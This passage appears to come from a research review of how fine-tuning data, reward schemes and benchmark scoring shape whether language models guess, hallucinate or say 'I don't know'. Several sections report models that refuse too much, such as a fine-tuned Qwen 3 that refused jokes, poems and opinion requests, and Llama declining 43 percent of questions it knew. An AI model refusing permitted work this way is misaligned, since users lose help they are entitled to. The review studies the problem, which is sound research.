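On familiar test questions, the models trained on true answers and on matched labels were mostly right. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers, while the one trained on matched labels said "I don't know" more often. The model trained on scattered labels abstained no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, although its training data contained just as many abstentions.

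Kang and colleagues explain this with what they call a "blind guess". Suppose a training question asks where someone was born, and the model has no information about that person. Nothing in the network connects the question to its answer, so the model is slow to learn this particular pair. It can reduce its loss more easily by learning what sort of response usually goes with unfamiliar questions. The best response of this kind is a single distribution, P, that it uses for all of them, chosen to minimize

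the sum of −log P(response) over the unfamiliar training examples.

As with the perfect clone, the training loss is lowest when P, the model's distribution over responses, matches the frequencies of the responses. If the training answers to unfamiliar questions are all true, P is spread over plausible names, places and dates, and the model picks one. If those answers are all "I don't know", the model learns to give that response instead. This would explain Schulman's point that correct answers can teach a model to guess, because it learns only that a definite answer follows an unfamiliar question.

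A second experiment shows that the unfamiliar examples, rather than the training set as a whole, determine how the model guesses. It used MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. In one version, the training answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar questions, guessing B or C with equal probability gives an average loss of log 2 (about 0.69), while guessing evenly among all four letters gives log 4 (about 1.39). Half of the training questions were unfamiliar, so B and C each made up 37.5 percent of all the training answers. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions instead approached 50 percent for each of the two letters, the same split as in the unfamiliar examples.

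The scattered labels resemble doubts copied from someone else. If the questions don't show when that person would have abstained, the model's best strategy is to abstain at the same rate on every question, like the imitator that refers one patient in ten at random. Suppose the model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and half of its training answers are "I don't know". It abstains on 50 questions whether the labels are matched or scattered. With matched labels, it could answer the 50 questions it knows and get them all right. With scattered labels, it abstains on 25 questions it knows and 25 it doesn't, and gets half of its 50 answers wrong.

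A real expert's labels would usually fall between matched and scattered, because small models more often lack the facts that larger models are unsure of. Kang and colleagues note that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

### A reward that makes guessing costly

Matched labels require someone to test the model and rewrite its training data. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers supply this information. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

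2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3,

which is more than zero only if p is greater than 0.6. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule again, with a threshold of 0.6 and all the points doubled. The probability p is the model's own chance of success, so what an expert knows or doubts has no effect on the best policy.

For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained another model that lost 3 points for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, answering is better whenever the chance of being correct is above zero. A random guess on a four-option question scores an average of 5 × 0.25 − 3, or −1.75 points, which is worse than abstaining for 0 but better than abstaining for −3. As questions became less familiar, the models that could abstain without penalty did so more often, while those that couldn't made more random guesses. The researchers plotted abstention against familiarity rather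 than confidence, so the results show the expected direction but not whether the models switched from abstaining to answering at 60 percent confidence.

Rewards could teach the models when to abstain only if the models already abstained sometimes, because a model that never abstains is never rewarded for it. Similarly, students that began by copying a teacher in the poisoned doors game rarely discovered the lock. Before the TriviaQA experiment, supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to say "I don't know" 40 percent of the time. Using supervised fine-tuning and then rewards follows Schulman's proposal.

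Training with rewards also requires scoring the model's answers. Checking every claim in a biography is slow, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. Reward models also make blind guesses about unfamiliar answers. When the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were all correct, or all incorrect, it learned to give that same rating to other unfamiliar answers, whether or not they were correct.

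Kang and colleagues used this to compare two reward models for biographies and plot summaries. They trained one on texts by GPT-3.5, which contained true claims that Llama 2 could not recognize as true. They trained the other on Llama 2's own texts, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects were more often false. An automatic fact-checker labeled the claims in both sets. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects, while the one trained on Llama 2's texts did not.

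| Training | True claims in biographies (%) | True claims in plot summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47 | 45 |
| Rewards from the judge trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53 | 54 |
| Rewards from the judge trained on Llama 2's own texts | 64 | 80 |

Learning from a better-informed writer therefore made the judge too generous, in the same way that it makes a student too confident.

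### Guessing or forgetting

A model that gets more questions wrong after fine-tuning may have learned to guess or may have forgotten facts it knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that the errors Gekhman's group had measured in 2024 come mostly from forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known well before fine-tuning. Accuracy on those facts reached 93 percent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. When the training set did not include unknown facts, accuracy stayed near its peak.

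To find the cause, the researchers taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds trained the model to give definite answers to questions it knew nothing about, so if copying that behavior caused the harm, both should have done similar harm. But with a million facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4.

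Kaplan and colleagues also mixed pieces of identifiers into the names to make them less like real ones. With 10,000 facts of each kind, forgetting increased with similarity to real city names:

| Invented place names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
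| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Similarity here is the cosine between the model's internal representations before fine-tuning, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The explanation treats the model as a memory in which similar names share storage. When training teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece, it also raises the score of "Greece" for every other place, in proportion to how much that place's representation overlaps with Bergadena's. Milan's overlaps a good deal, so enough of these updates can raise its score for "Greece" above its score for "Italy". Training on an identifier does little damage because its representation overlaps much less with Milan's.

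This supports an objection to Goldberg's essay, that training on "Solo" may teach the model the fact itself. It also suggests that learning the new fact may damage the model's knowledge of related facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps the training answers unchanged but penalizes the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

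This result is weaker evidence against the behavior-cloning explanation in general. The model had once answered all the test questions correctly, so they measure forgetting, but Schulman's concern was questions the model could never answer. A habit of guessing about "Loc_fcfb46ee" also might not carry over to questions about real cities, which look very different. Kang's result does not depend on forgetting, since the models trained on matched and scattered labels had equal numbers of abstentions to learn from but abstained on different questions. The two explanations are compatible, because a model could lose a fact through interference and then give a blind guess in its place.

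Training a model from scratch can also produce confident errors. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on biographies of invented people. As soon as it began to learn facts about these people, it also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data. It was still less confident about them than about the people it had been trained on, so its confidence could still help distinguish the two groups. When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of its old knowledge within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

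### Cutting answers down to what the model can recall

Most of these experiments use short questions that a model answers from memory, a limitation that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also notes. In ordinary fine-tuning data, an answer can run to several paragraphs and contain both known and unknown facts, so replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" would also discard the facts the model knows.

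Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training on unfamiliar text can encourage false claims. For prompts that call for facts, their method replaces the human's answer with one from the model before fine-tuning, assuming that the model will mostly write what it knows. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced UNIT, which keeps the original answer and trains the model to add a statement of its uncertainty. A variant, UNIT-cut, instead deletes claims the model gives a low probability.

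Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared FLAME and UNIT-cut with a method of their own, Recall Rewrite, which tests the model on each claim. They used 3,467 prompts and answers written by volunteers and contributors to the Open Assistant project, and a 4B model, Qwen 3, before any instruction tuning. Another model, GPT-5 mini, did the editing. The method has four steps:

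1. GPT-5 mini splits each answer into separate claims and marks those that require knowledge. About 62 percent did.
2. For each of these claims, it writes five questions, and Qwen 3 answers each one twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that implies it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes a refusal.

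The procedure requires two questions in case one gives the answer away, and it allows some contradictions in case a question is vague and has several correct answers. It removed 20.6 percent of the claims that required knowledge. One of these correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. Qwen 3 had answered 27 percent all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewritten answer leaves out the figure and keeps the rest.

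Becker and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen 3 on each version of the data and asked for biographies of 500 people. An automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 |
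| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen 3 | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5 |

FLAME did not help. A model that writes its own training answers may include false claims, and fine-tuning then trains it to repeat them. When Becker and colleagues checked such answers against Wikipedia and kept only the supported claims, the fine-tuned model's share of supported claims rose to 42.3 percent, but their number fell to 3,663. UNIT-cut raised the share by 9 points with almost no loss of supported claims and no increase in refusals. Alibaba's version, which had much more training of several kinds, refused about as often as Recall Rewrite but made more than twice as many supported claims, so the low coverage is not an inevitable result of refusing.

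### What the refusals gained and cost

Part of the rise from 36.0 to 56.2 percent arose because the two models didn't write about all the same people. On the 248 people for whom both wrote a biography, the model trained on the original answers averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, or 49 percent true. The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56 percent. So about 8 of the 20 points came from more accurate biographies, and the other 12 came from the Recall Rewrite model declining to write about people whose biographies would have been mostly false.

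Based on the two models' figures, false claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims fell by about 2,500. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a false claim is. Becker and colleagues also report a score that rises from 34.1 to 76.4, but it counts every refusal as a fully supported answer, so a model that refused everything would score 100. They warn against reading the increase as better writing at equal coverage.

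The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people, most of whom the ordinary model described inaccurately. The ordinary model attempted 248 of them. Fewer than 40 percent of its claims were true for 224 of these people, and at least 70 percent were true for only one. In one error, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. On a broader set of 500 subjects, about half of them without a Wikipedia page, the Recall Rewrite model refused 55 times. The ordinary model was mostly right about eight of those subjects, including the drug Lovenox, about which all 21 of its claims were correct.

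### The same refusals beside different answers

Recall Rewrite removes unknown claims from the training data and adds refusals, so the comparison above doesn't show which change taught the model to refuse. Becker and colleagues therefore made three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which claims were kept in the other 1,777 answers. One set kept only known claims, one kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and one kept only unknown claims. All three kept claims that required no knowledge.

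| Known share of the knowledge claims in training (%) | Refusals in 500 biographies | Supported claims | Supported share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |

Refusals made up 14.5 percent of the training answers in every set, but the models refused 43, 3 and 1 percent of the biography requests. Models trained on the same demonstrations of deferral can therefore defer at very different rates, depending on what the other answers train them to do.

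The blind guess may explain these results. If the other training answers contain only claims the model knows, refusals are the main response it is trained to give when it lacks knowledge, so it refuses when asked about an unfamiliar name. If those answers also contain unknown claims, training pairs missing knowledge with confident statements far more often than with refusals. Raising the share of known claims from 0 to 50 percent made little difference, which suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may not be enough.

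The sets still differed in the number of claims per answer, which averaged 16.5 when all were known and 12.6 when none were, because unknown claims were scarcer. The test also covers only one model and one collection of answers. The full method had a smaller effect on OLMo 3, a 7B model, raising refusals from 3 to 120 and the supported share from 37.3 to 47.3 percent.

The refusals were still necessary. When Becker and colleagues used the usual filter but kept only 100 refusals in the training data, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the supported share was 43.9 percent instead of 56.2 percent. Developers have to choose the number of refusal examples, which affects how readily the model refuses.

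### Refusals that came from the editor

Qwen 3's answers determined which claims to remove, but GPT-5 mini selected which answers to replace with refusals, and its selections were sometimes poor. Seven of the 302 refusals replaced answers from which it had removed nothing. One prompt stated that all pizzas are food and that the writer had eaten no food that day, then asked whether the writer had eaten any pizza. The original answer, "No", required only logic. In 114 cases, the filter had removed at most a quarter of the claims that required knowledge, and more than half of those answers contained code. Requests for a joke and for a drawing made of text characters also received refusals.

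The fine-tuned model picked up these mistakes. On a 541-prompt test of instruction following, it refused 30 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and opinions. It got 13 percent of those 30 right, compared with 67 percent for the ordinary model, and the two models did about equally well on the rest. The fine-tuned model had copied the editor's poor judgment about when to refuse, even though the method was meant to fit the data to the model's own knowledge.

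The filter also makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 because three of Qwen 3's ten answers named the wrong city, although nine gave the right year. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answers. The filter removed them because too few of Qwen 3's answers matched the claim closely enough, which may reflect badly chosen questions rather than missing knowledge.

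UnknownBench pairs answerable questions with ones that have false premises or invented concepts. The Recall Rewrite model refused more of the unanswerable questions than the ordinary model did, but it also refused more of the answerable ones. With invented concepts, it refused 66 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 44 percent for the ordinary model, while the share of refusals that were justified fell from 79 to 71 percent. Nobody could answer a question about an invented concept, so the test measures a different skill from recognizing the limits of one's own competence. The ordinary model refused 44 percent of those questions, yet it wrote biographies of 496 out of 500 people.

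### Lowering confidence without changing the answer

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) changes the loss and leaves the training answers as they are. Its data are about 266,000 prompts from real users, with answers by DeepSeek-V3. Each sentence has a risk score between 0 and 1, which is higher when its facts have less support. A sentence that relies on a riskier one takes on the higher score. For risky facts, PRISM adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the next word of the training answer. The ordinary loss pushes p up and the penalty pushes it down, more strongly for riskier facts.

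The penalty applies only if the word is the model's top choice and would remain so after its probability was cut in proportion to the risk. Suppose the answer gives the year 1912, the model assigns 80 percent to 1912 and 10 percent to 1913, and the risk is 0.5. Halving the probability of 1912 leaves it at 40 percent, and dividing the rest among the other words in proportion to their original probabilities raises 1913 to 30 percent. The penalty applies because 1912 is still ahead. At a risk of 0.6, 1912 would fall to 32 percent and 1913 would rise to 34 percent, so the penalty would not apply. The rule keeps the training from favoring a different answer, but it also exempts some of the riskiest facts.

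Recall Rewrite tests whether the model can recall a claim, while PRISM's risk score measures how well supported the claim is. A well-supported fact that the model never learned, the kind that concerned Schulman, can therefore get a low risk score and little or no penalty. PRISM also doesn't teach abstention. When it lowers the model's probability for 1912, that probability moves to other words that were already likely, such as 1913, so "I don't know" gains only if it was already among them.

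Average scores on three tests of factual accuracy rose by 0.5 points for a 4B Qwen 3 model, 2.8 points for an 8B one and 1.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. With the 4B model, other penalty strengths gave averages ranging from slightly below to slightly above that of ordinary fine-tuning, so the 0.5-point gain may be noise. Two of the three tests, TriviaQA and PopQA, supplied five retrieved passages with each question, so they measure how well a model uses documents as well as what it remembers. Neither gives credit for declining to answer.

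## Learning to say "I don't know" from one's own record or another's

An abstention dataset is a set of questions where some of the training answers are "I don't know". Its builder can choose which questions get that answer using the record of the model being trained or another's. Kang and colleagues showed that randomly placed abstentions teach a model nothing about its own limits. Abstentions based on another model's failures would not be random, because those failures cluster on questions that many models find hard.

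### Labels from the model's own answers

The simplest way to build such a dataset is to ask the model each training question once. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this with three small open models in *R-Tuning*. They added "I am sure" to the training example when the model's answer was right and "I am unsure" when it was wrong. Both kinds of example kept the correct answer, so the fine-tuned model gives an answer and then labels it sure or unsure. In a variant that sorts the questions without using the correct answers, they asked the model each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This version was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in 8 of 12 comparisons.

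In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each TriviaQA question ten times and counted it as known only if all ten answers were right. The training data paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and every other question with a fixed refusal. By this standard, 45 percent of the 11,313 test questions counted as known.

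Before any of this training, the model almost never declined to answer. When the researchers simply told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, it answered 37 percent of the questions correctly and rightly declined another 30 percent, for a total of 67 percent. Fine-tuning on the abstention dataset raised the total to 75 percent.

### Labels from another model

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama model on datasets built from the answers of two other models, Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B. The questions and procedure stayed the same, but Llama was now trained to refuse the questions that Mistral or Baichuan didn't know the answers to.

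| Source of the labels | Declined, of questions Llama didn't know (%) | Declined, of questions Llama knew (%) | Right answers, of all questions (%) | Right answers plus justified refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 84 | 43 | 28.6 | 74.8 |
| Mistral | 92 | 61 | 18.4 | 69.0 |
| Baichuan | 97 | 81 | 8.9 | 61.9 |

Training the model on labels based on another model's answers made it less useful. With labels from Baichuan's answers, it did worse than it had with a one-line instruction and no training. Cheng and colleagues concluded that an abstention dataset has to come from the model's own answers.

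This comparison is flawed, however, because Mistral and Baichuan failed more questions than Llama did. Their datasets therefore contained more refusals, and training on more refusals tends to make a model decline more questions of both kinds. Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, of how well two kinds of stimulus are told apart that adjusts for this. It is the difference between the two refusal rates after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. A model that declines known and unknown questions equally often has a d′ of zero. Llama's d′ is 1.18 when trained with its own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's.

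By this measure, Llama learned to tell the two kinds of question apart almost as well from Mistral's labels as from its own. The deferral pattern it copied mostly suited it, but it also copied a deferral rate that was wrong for it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

Both of the other models knew less than Llama, so the experiment covers only Gao's less dangerous case, in which the imitator defers on questions it could have answered. A student that copied the refusals of a better-informed model would probably decline too rarely. R1's students are the closest example so far, but R1 declined so few questions that its students had almost no refusals to copy.

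### Two models that know different things

Mistral's labels could work for Llama because the two models fail on many of the same questions. To test whether a model also has information about its limits that no other model has, researchers have asked models to predict each other's successes.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share that were correct as the training target. The estimates also changed with information in the prompt. A model with 52 billion parameters estimated an 18 percent chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78 percent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall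 of Fame.

Such estimates might reflect what the model knows, or only how hard a question is for anyone. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12B models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The models agreed on most test questions, but A alone answered 650 correctly, and B alone answered 826 correctly. If B declined exactly the questions it would get wrong, and A copied that pattern perfectly, A would answer 826 questions wrongly and decline 650 that it could have answered correctly.

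On these disputed questions, each model's average estimate was higher where it was right than where the other model was. A averaged 46.3 percent where it was right and 40.8 percent where B was, while B averaged 47.7 percent and 40.9 percent respectively. So the estimates contained something specific to each model, though not much. But each model had trained on its own record of successes and failures, which alone could account for the difference.

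A second experiment kept the record fixed and varied the model that learned from it. The score is how often a question the target model could answer got a higher estimate than one it couldn't.

| Model that learned to predict | Predicting A's successes (%) | Predicting B's successes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86.3 | 84.6 |
| B | 86.3 | 87.2 |

Model B predicted itself better than model A predicted it, but A was no better than B at predicting A. On average, a model predicting itself scored about 1.3 points higher than the other model did. Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging.

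### Signals of familiarity inside a model

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, offers a possible reason why a model might learn to say "I don't know" better from its own record than from another's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case study of how a model distinguishes people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. The mechanism that detects whether a name is familiar appeared to work separately from those that retrieve facts about it. A signal like this depends on what the model's own training covered, so another model's refusals could not supply it. The signal could also be wrong, for instance when the model recognizes a name but never learned the fact in question.

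Xi and colleagues' probe predicted from Qwen3-14B's internal activity whether its answer would be right. This shows that a model can hold useful information about its chances of being right, but not that the information is private. A second model reading the same question might have an equally good signal about the first one's chances, and only a comparison between models can rule that out. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made such comparisons for models' predictions of their own behavior and argued that models can learn about themselves by introspection. But predicting one's own behavior is a different task from predicting whether one's answers are correct, and the later evidence on correctness points against introspection.

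### Predictors that work for any model

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When given the answer, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, because it had more knowledge of the material and so was better at checking answers, including Llama's. When given only the question, the two did about equally well. Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6 percent of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2 percent of the time.

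Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. The figures without answers support this only weakly. Llama got 78.3 percent of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model. Their equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that they were equally good at predicting which questions Llama would miss.

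In their other main experiment, which is more informative, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge answers, using the record of either one model or eight. "Ranking" in the table is how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one.

| Model whose answers it judged | Accuracy, that model's record (%) | Accuracy, eight models' records (%) | Ranking, that model's record (%) | Ranking, eight models' records (%) |
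|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 89.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.6 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (itself) | 81.4 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 86.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, not among the eight | 78.7 | 80.0 | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, not among the eight | 87.3 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 87.7 |

A predictor trained on eight models' records did at least as well as one trained on the target's own record in almost every comparison, even for models outside those eight. It had eight times as many training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. It also saw the answers, so some of its accuracy came from information about the subject matter rather than about which questions are hard. But training on eight records also improved accuracy by about 2 points when the predictor saw only the question, so the models did find some of the same questions hard. Zhang and colleagues had also found this overlap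 when they tested GPT-3.5 on R-Tuning's questions. In 13 of 15 comparisons, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions that the smaller model had failed.

Two further results suggest that a model's own record mainly adds information about how often that model is right, and much less about which questions it gets right. When Xiao and colleagues hid the name of the model that had given each answer, the predictor's accuracy fell from 78.9 to 76.3 percent, but its score for ranking the answers hardly changed, from 85.2 to 84.7 percent. A predictor trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. After the researchers adjusted its scores using 5 percent of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 examples, the error fell to 0.031.

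This fits the results with Mistral's labels. Models largely agree on which questions are harder, so a student can learn that ordering from another model's refusals. Models differ in where along the ordering their answers become unreliable, and finding that point requires some of the student's own results, though perhaps not many. The remaining gaps, like the 650 and 826 questions on which A and B differed, don't follow the shared ordering. No other model's refusals can reveal them, and testing the student on a few hundred questions would find only a small fraction.

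### Models that decline too much

Labels from a model's own record can also make it too cautious. After training on its own labels, Cheng and colleagues' Llama model declined 43 percent of the questions it knew. Their standard was part of the cause, because it trained the model to refuse even a question it answered correctly nine times out of ten. When they lowered the standard, the model declined less and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones.

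They reduced the problem with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The better response was the right answer rather than a refusal for known questions, and a refusal rather than the model's own wrong answer for unknown ones. Right answers rose from 28.6 to 39.3 percent of all questions and justified refusals fell from 46.2 to 38.6 percent, so their total rose from 74.8 to 77.9 percent. On Natural Questions, a harder test where only a quarter of the questions were known, the same training lowered the total from 69.9 to 66.5 percent because it made the model readier to answer.

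*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may get a question right by luck or wrong because of how it formatted the answer, so similar questions can end up with opposite labels. The paper's method, GeoDe, addresses these errors by training a probe to predict, from the model's internal activity at the end of a question, whether the model will answer correctly. The probe's boundary separates the questions it predicts the model will get right from the rest. GeoDe keeps only the quarter of the questions farthest from this boundary and labels each according to its side.

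An and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100, giving credit both for answering questions the original model could answer correctly and for declining those it couldn't. The figures below are for TriviaQA.

| Training labels | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Probe's prediction, all questions | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| Probe's prediction, clearest quarter only | 77.1 | 77.6 |

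Dropping the borderline questions helped both models, while using the probe's labels without dropping any helped only one. The gains are modest. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, the Llama model's score rose from 25.4 to 30.7, which is still low. Training only on clear cases also leaves out the borderline ones, where deciding whether to defer is hardest.

### An extra option that invites abstention

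A model can also abstain because of the question's format. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

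The word "Unknown" itself hardly mattered, since the models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often when Ling and colleagues substituted them. One model described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. In about 41 percent of abstentions, the model's written reasoning had reached the correct answer. *AbstentionBench* found the reverse in reasoning models, which expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

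Ling and colleagues argue that models learn the outward form of abstention from their training examples. An example in which the assistant abstains because a problem has no solution looks just like one in which the problem is too hard for it. When models were asked why they had abstained, their answers attributed it to a fault in the problem at least 94.6 percent of the time, although every problem had an answer. Among three versions of the 7B model Olmo 3, offering an extra option raised the probability of "Unknown" most in the version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy written answers, and least in the one trained only by reinforcement learning. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning made the smaller models choose "Unknown" more often, but the effect nearly disappeared in the larger ones.

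But not all of these abstentions were mistakes. When the researchers removed the option and asked the models the questions they had abstained on, they got about 66 percent right, where guessing would give 50. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, that means it knew only about a third of them. Before the option was added, the models had averaged 79 percent on all the problems, so they abstained more on the harder ones. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, answering the questions they skipped would have gained points at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and lost them at 0.75. The option seems to have changed how readily the models deferred, but which questions they deferred on still depended partly on what they didn't know.

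Models without instruction tuning can have the opposite fault. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the choices in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", even their 52B model chose that option too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse.

### What later training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* used 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, to measure the 24 percent drop in abstention after reasoning training. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog but provides only the dose per kilogram, not the dog's weight.

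Differences in knowledge between expert and imitator can't easily explain why a model abstains less on questions with missing information. The reason to abstain is in the question, which both can see, so an expert could demonstrate this kind of deferral. The training may have contained too few demonstrations. In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning made the model abstain more on most kinds of question but much less on those with missing information, and *AbstentionBench* suggests that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. A shortage of demonstrations can't explain the later drop during reinforcement learning, which didn't use any.

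Larger Llama models did no better on the benchmark than smaller ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier. An automatic judge decided whether each reply counted as abstention, and it agreed with people 88 percent of the time.

### Tests that score "I don't know" as an error

Kalai and colleagues attribute the low rate of abstention to how benchmarks are scored, without reference to imitation. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that can correctly answer 50 of 100 questions scores 50 if it abstains on the rest, but 55 if it guesses and gets one in ten of them right.

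*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two models that are identical except that one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher, so developers who choose models and training methods by their benchmark results will tend to favor guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the field's main benchmarks reward guessing in this way, and they doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can offset that. They want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention.

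The benchmarks cause hallucinations only indirectly, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They do so through developers' choices or through reinforcement learning that uses the same scoring. According to Kalai and colleagues, training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error also destroys the calibration a model has after pretraining.

Both accounts predict overconfident models, but for different reasons. If imitation is the main cause, a model's abstentions should depend on which answers it copied and how its knowledge differs from the expert's. If grading is the main cause, they should depend on how heavily errors are penalized compared with abstentions, and what the model copied first should matter little after enough graded training.

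Kang and colleagues' experiments support both accounts. With scoring unchanged, moving the same number of "I don't know" labels to different questions changed which questions a model abstained on. Changing the penalty for abstaining also changed how often it abstained, even though what it had copied stayed the same. Both causes are therefore real, but it is uncertain how much each contributes to the behavior of widely used models.

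Scoring and imitation can also act in sequence. DeepSeek's small models learned from R1's written solutions and were released without reinforcement learning of their own, yet they almost never declined to answer. Reinforcement learning had trained R1 to produce correct answers, so scoring may have discouraged it from abstaining. The small models, which needed to abstain more often, may then have learned to answer regardless by imitating R1.

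An experiment could separate the two accounts by varying both the source of the abstention labels and the penalty for wrong answers. Researchers would fine-tune copies of one model on abstention labels from either its own record or that of a much better-informed model. Every copy would then get the same amount of reinforcement learning, but only half would lose a point for each wrong answer. If the grading account is right, copies with the same scoring should end up alike, whichever labels they started with. If the imitation account is right, copies that started with the better-informed model's labels should keep guessing on questions that only that model could answer, even when they lose points for errors. That could happen if they never try abstaining on those questions and so are never rewarded for it.

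A simpler test changes only the instructions. *Reproducing the experiments*, the code released with the *Nature* paper, puts all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models under several instructions about when to abstain. The results can show whether a model withholds mainly wrong answers when an instruction penalizes errors. If so, it already had a usable signal of which answers were likely to be wrong, but ordinary scoring didn't reward it for abstaining. If it withholds right and wrong answers in equal proportion, better benchmark scoring won't be enough, and the model will need training on its own record.

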